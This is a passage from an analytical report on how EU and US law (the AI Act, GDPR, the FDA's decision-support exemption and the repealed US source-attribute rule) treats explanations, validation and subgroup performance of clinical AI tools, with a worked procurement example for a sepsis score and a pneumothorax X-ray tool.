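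Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy a hospital can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The vendor must also describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". A vendor whose X-ray tool produces no heat map could therefore argue that the requirement to describe the tool's ability to explain its output does not apply.

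Vendors must also keep a technical file for the authorities that describes the system's general logic, the relevance of its parameters and its accuracy for specific groups. This file is the closest thing the Act requires to a dataset-level explanation, but the hospital has no general right to see it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not prescribe a format for explanations. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see heat maps and override the biased models, but the models still misled them, so a system could comply with Article 14 as written and still not make human oversight effective.

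Vendors are not yet bound by any of these duties, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

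Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the others for high-risk systems are unfinished. So no European standard yet defines "sufficiently transparent" in technical terms or specifies whether an explanation must pass a test of faithfulness.

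Medical devices may never come under the Act's full high-risk rules. The Omnibus has already moved machinery out of them, and it lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law protects people equally well. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate, pending reform of the device laws could take medical devices out too. TÜV organizations earn money from device assessments, but the machinery precedent makes the warning credible.

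For now, an EU hospital relies mainly on the Medical Device Regulation. It requires clinical evidence and instructions stating the intended patients and the device's performance, but it has no rule on explaining an algorithm's output.

### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and the decision's main elements. The hospital, not the vendor, must provide these explanations. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient could therefore invoke it for an emergency triage tool, but not for an X-ray tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

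The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

It is unclear whether the Article 86 right to an explanation applies yet. The amended *Article 113* postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not address, so the right would apply from 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is also postponed, so a hospital could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. If the hospital is wrong, it must give patients explanations 16 months before vendors have to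 supply the information needed for those explanations.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

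The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the toy infection model, for instance, a hospital could tell the man what his predicted risk would have been with normal lactate. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

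The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. The text in the melanoma experiment would probably fail this test, since a language model wrote it to justify another model's prediction.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a doctor weighs a sepsis score alongside other information. It could apply to software that orders a waiting list without anyone reviewing the result. But in 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose triage nurses follow a vendor's score nearly every time may be close to that situation.

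### When an explanation exempts software from review

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool at all. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as ECGs.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, for example from the patient's record.
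3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An X-ray tool fails the first condition however good its explanations are. For other software, the fourth condition is often the hardest to meet. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended a plain-language summary of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, with enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. It also recommended pointing out the patient's missing or unexpected values. Most of this information is about the whole model, and none of it requires Shapley values or any other attribution.

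The same guidance gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, since a clinician who has to act at once has little time for review. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and became more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but independent review remains a condition because the statute requires it.

The FDA has no general requirement to explain the predictions of software that it regulates as a device. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary transparency principles for machine learning devices. These recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and known biases, and about its logic "when available".

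### Model cards and their repeal

A model card is a short document that describes a model for the people who use or buy it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed the format in 2019. It lists the intended use, the training and test data, and performance broken down by group and by combinations of groups. A card can show that a model does worse in older women, but it usually does not describe the features behind the model's predictions.

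US rules made this a requirement in January 2025, through the certification program for electronic health record software. A certified product that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation* sorts these into nine categories, including quantitative measures of performance and a schedule for repeating validation or fairness assessments. The product had to give users access to a plain-language description, directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule covered tools that predict sepsis or detect tumors in images, as Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability* notes, but only if the developer of the certified software supplied them.

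ONC, the federal office that runs the program (the first section calls it ASTP, its name at the time), has repealed this requirement in a rule known as HTI-5. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the effective date as 28 December. The source attributes remain law until then, but a hospital that signs a contract now cannot count on them. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards.

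Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams who choose and monitor software.

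The objection is a good one, because a purchasing committee has weeks to read a model card that a nurse with 20 seconds to spare will not open. ONC's evidence is about clinicians at the bedside, so it shows little about whether committees used the cards. ONC's suggestion that the FDA will fill the gap is also weak, because many decision support tools inside record software never go through device review. ONC's risk management requirement for developers ends on the same day.

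### Which rules require figures for subgroups?

| Rule | Level it mainly concerns | Subgroup figures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Dataset | "When appropriate" | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Patient and dataset | No | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Patient | No | Disputable |
| GDPR | Patient | No | In force |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Dataset | Not expressly | In force |
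| FDA exemption for decision support | Patient and dataset | Recommended | In force |
| FDA transparency principles | Dataset | Recommended | Voluntary |
| US source attributes | Dataset | Yes, as measures of fairness | Ends 28 December |

None of these rules specifically requires a disease-level explanation. A vendor of the 23-output ECG model could comply with all of them without showing what the model relies on when it reports a heart attack.

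Only the US source attributes clearly call for more than an overall figure, and even they let the developer choose the groups and measures. In the example of 1,000 patients from the section on hidden failures, a vendor could report a sensitivity of 92% and meet most of the requirements in the table, even though the model missed 60% of cases in the small group.

The US nondiscrimination rule instead puts the duty on the hospital, which must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require the vendor to report error rates. It might also not cover an X-ray network that was never given a patient's race or age but can infer them from the image.

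Even a strict reading of Article 13 might not cover the patients at greatest risk. A vendor asked about "groups of persons" will naturally report accuracy by age and sex, and the pneumothorax network that did much worse on patients without a chest drain could look accurate in such a report. If the vendor knew about the drains, it would have to disclose them as a circumstance that affects accuracy. If it had never checked, it might have nothing to disclose, so the wording gives vendors a slight incentive not to check.

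The EU's Omnibus gives hospitals a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only vendors of high-risk systems had this legal basis.

### A hospital buys two tools

Suppose a US hospital plans to install two tools in January 2027. One is a sepsis score that comes with the hospital's record software and that the FDA has not reviewed. The other is an FDA-cleared X-ray tool that detects pneumothorax. A hospital in the EU is buying the same X-ray tool.

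| | Sepsis score, US | X-ray tool, US | X-ray tool, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | A basis the clinician can review, if the vendor relies on the FDA exemption | No explanation required | No explanation required before August 2028 |
| One disease | Nothing about what the score relies on for sepsis | Test results for pneumothorax, but not what the tool relies on | The same |
| Whole dataset | No source attributes | Labeling and a public summary of the evidence for clearance | Instructions with the intended patients and performance |
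| Subgroups | Whatever the vendor offers | Often incomplete | Often incomplete |

Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found subgroup results for only a small share of FDA-approved AI devices, so "often incomplete" is probably too mild a description.

The hospitals would have to ask for the rest. If either tool displays attributions, the vendor should state the method and the reference, and supply faithfulness test results. For the pneumothorax tool, the most useful figure to request is its sensitivity in patients without a chest drain. For the sepsis score, Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the former 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. It also advises hospitals to record which alerts clinicians override, because no federal rule will require the developer of such a score to monitor it after installation.

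A contract cannot easily replace a rule that requires evidence on subgroups, because a small hospital has little power to make a vendor produce that evidence. The vendor can produce it far more easily than any of its customers. Suppose the hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a month, and a tenth of them have had a transplant. It would need 15 months to collect 30 transplant cases, the minimum group size in the prostate cancer protocol. A vendor with 50 similar customers could collect them in about nine days.

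### Explanation or validation?

The main argument for requiring explanations is that individuals need them to challenge unfair decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. A validation study does not solve this problem. If software moved a patient down a waiting list because of somebody else's blood test, an AUROC of 0.90 would not help that patient. They would need to know that the blood test affected the decision before they could dispute it. The Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to this purpose, since people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

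Explanations can also expose shortcuts that still work at a second hospital, as some did in the Covid-19 study. A regulator that relied on accuracy alone could approve a model that uses them.

Ghassemi and colleagues prefer rigorous validation to patient-level explanations, and the dispute over those explanations gives regulators a practical reason to agree. A regulator can check a validation claim against outcomes, such as whether a patient had sepsis, but has no known correct answer against which to check a heat map. Different methods also produce different maps, so a vendor that must supply one can choose the map cardiologists like best, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

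Under its exemption, the FDA does not check whether a recommendation is accurate if clinicians can review the basis for it. This is sensible for a readable score like NEWS, but much riskier for a complex model with a summary attached, because safety then depends on clinicians noticing when the software is wrong. In the Johns Hopkins study, most physicians given wrong advice did not reach the right diagnosis.

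The repeal of the source attributes weakens both explanation and validation. The attributes required developers to disclose, among other things, how they had validated the tool and how well it performed, though not to explain single predictions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Clinical utility is a fair standard for something shown to clinicians but an odd one for test results.

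Nonalgorithmic describes a government program that checked how its AI tools worked in practice. In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments, software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not approved. This is not an error rate if the software was only meant to pass doubtful cases to a person. Without records of the clinicians' review, nobody could have asked whether the software was making errors, and an explanation of each refusal would not have revealed how many of these requests clinicians later approved.

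If a regulator can enforce only one requirement, validation with results for subgroups is a better choice than explanations of single decisions, because it protects patients who will never learn that a model was involved in their care. Explanations of single decisions matter most where no clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to roughly the same cases. A vendor that chooses to display explanations should have to show that they are faithful to the model, just as it has to support a claim about accuracy.
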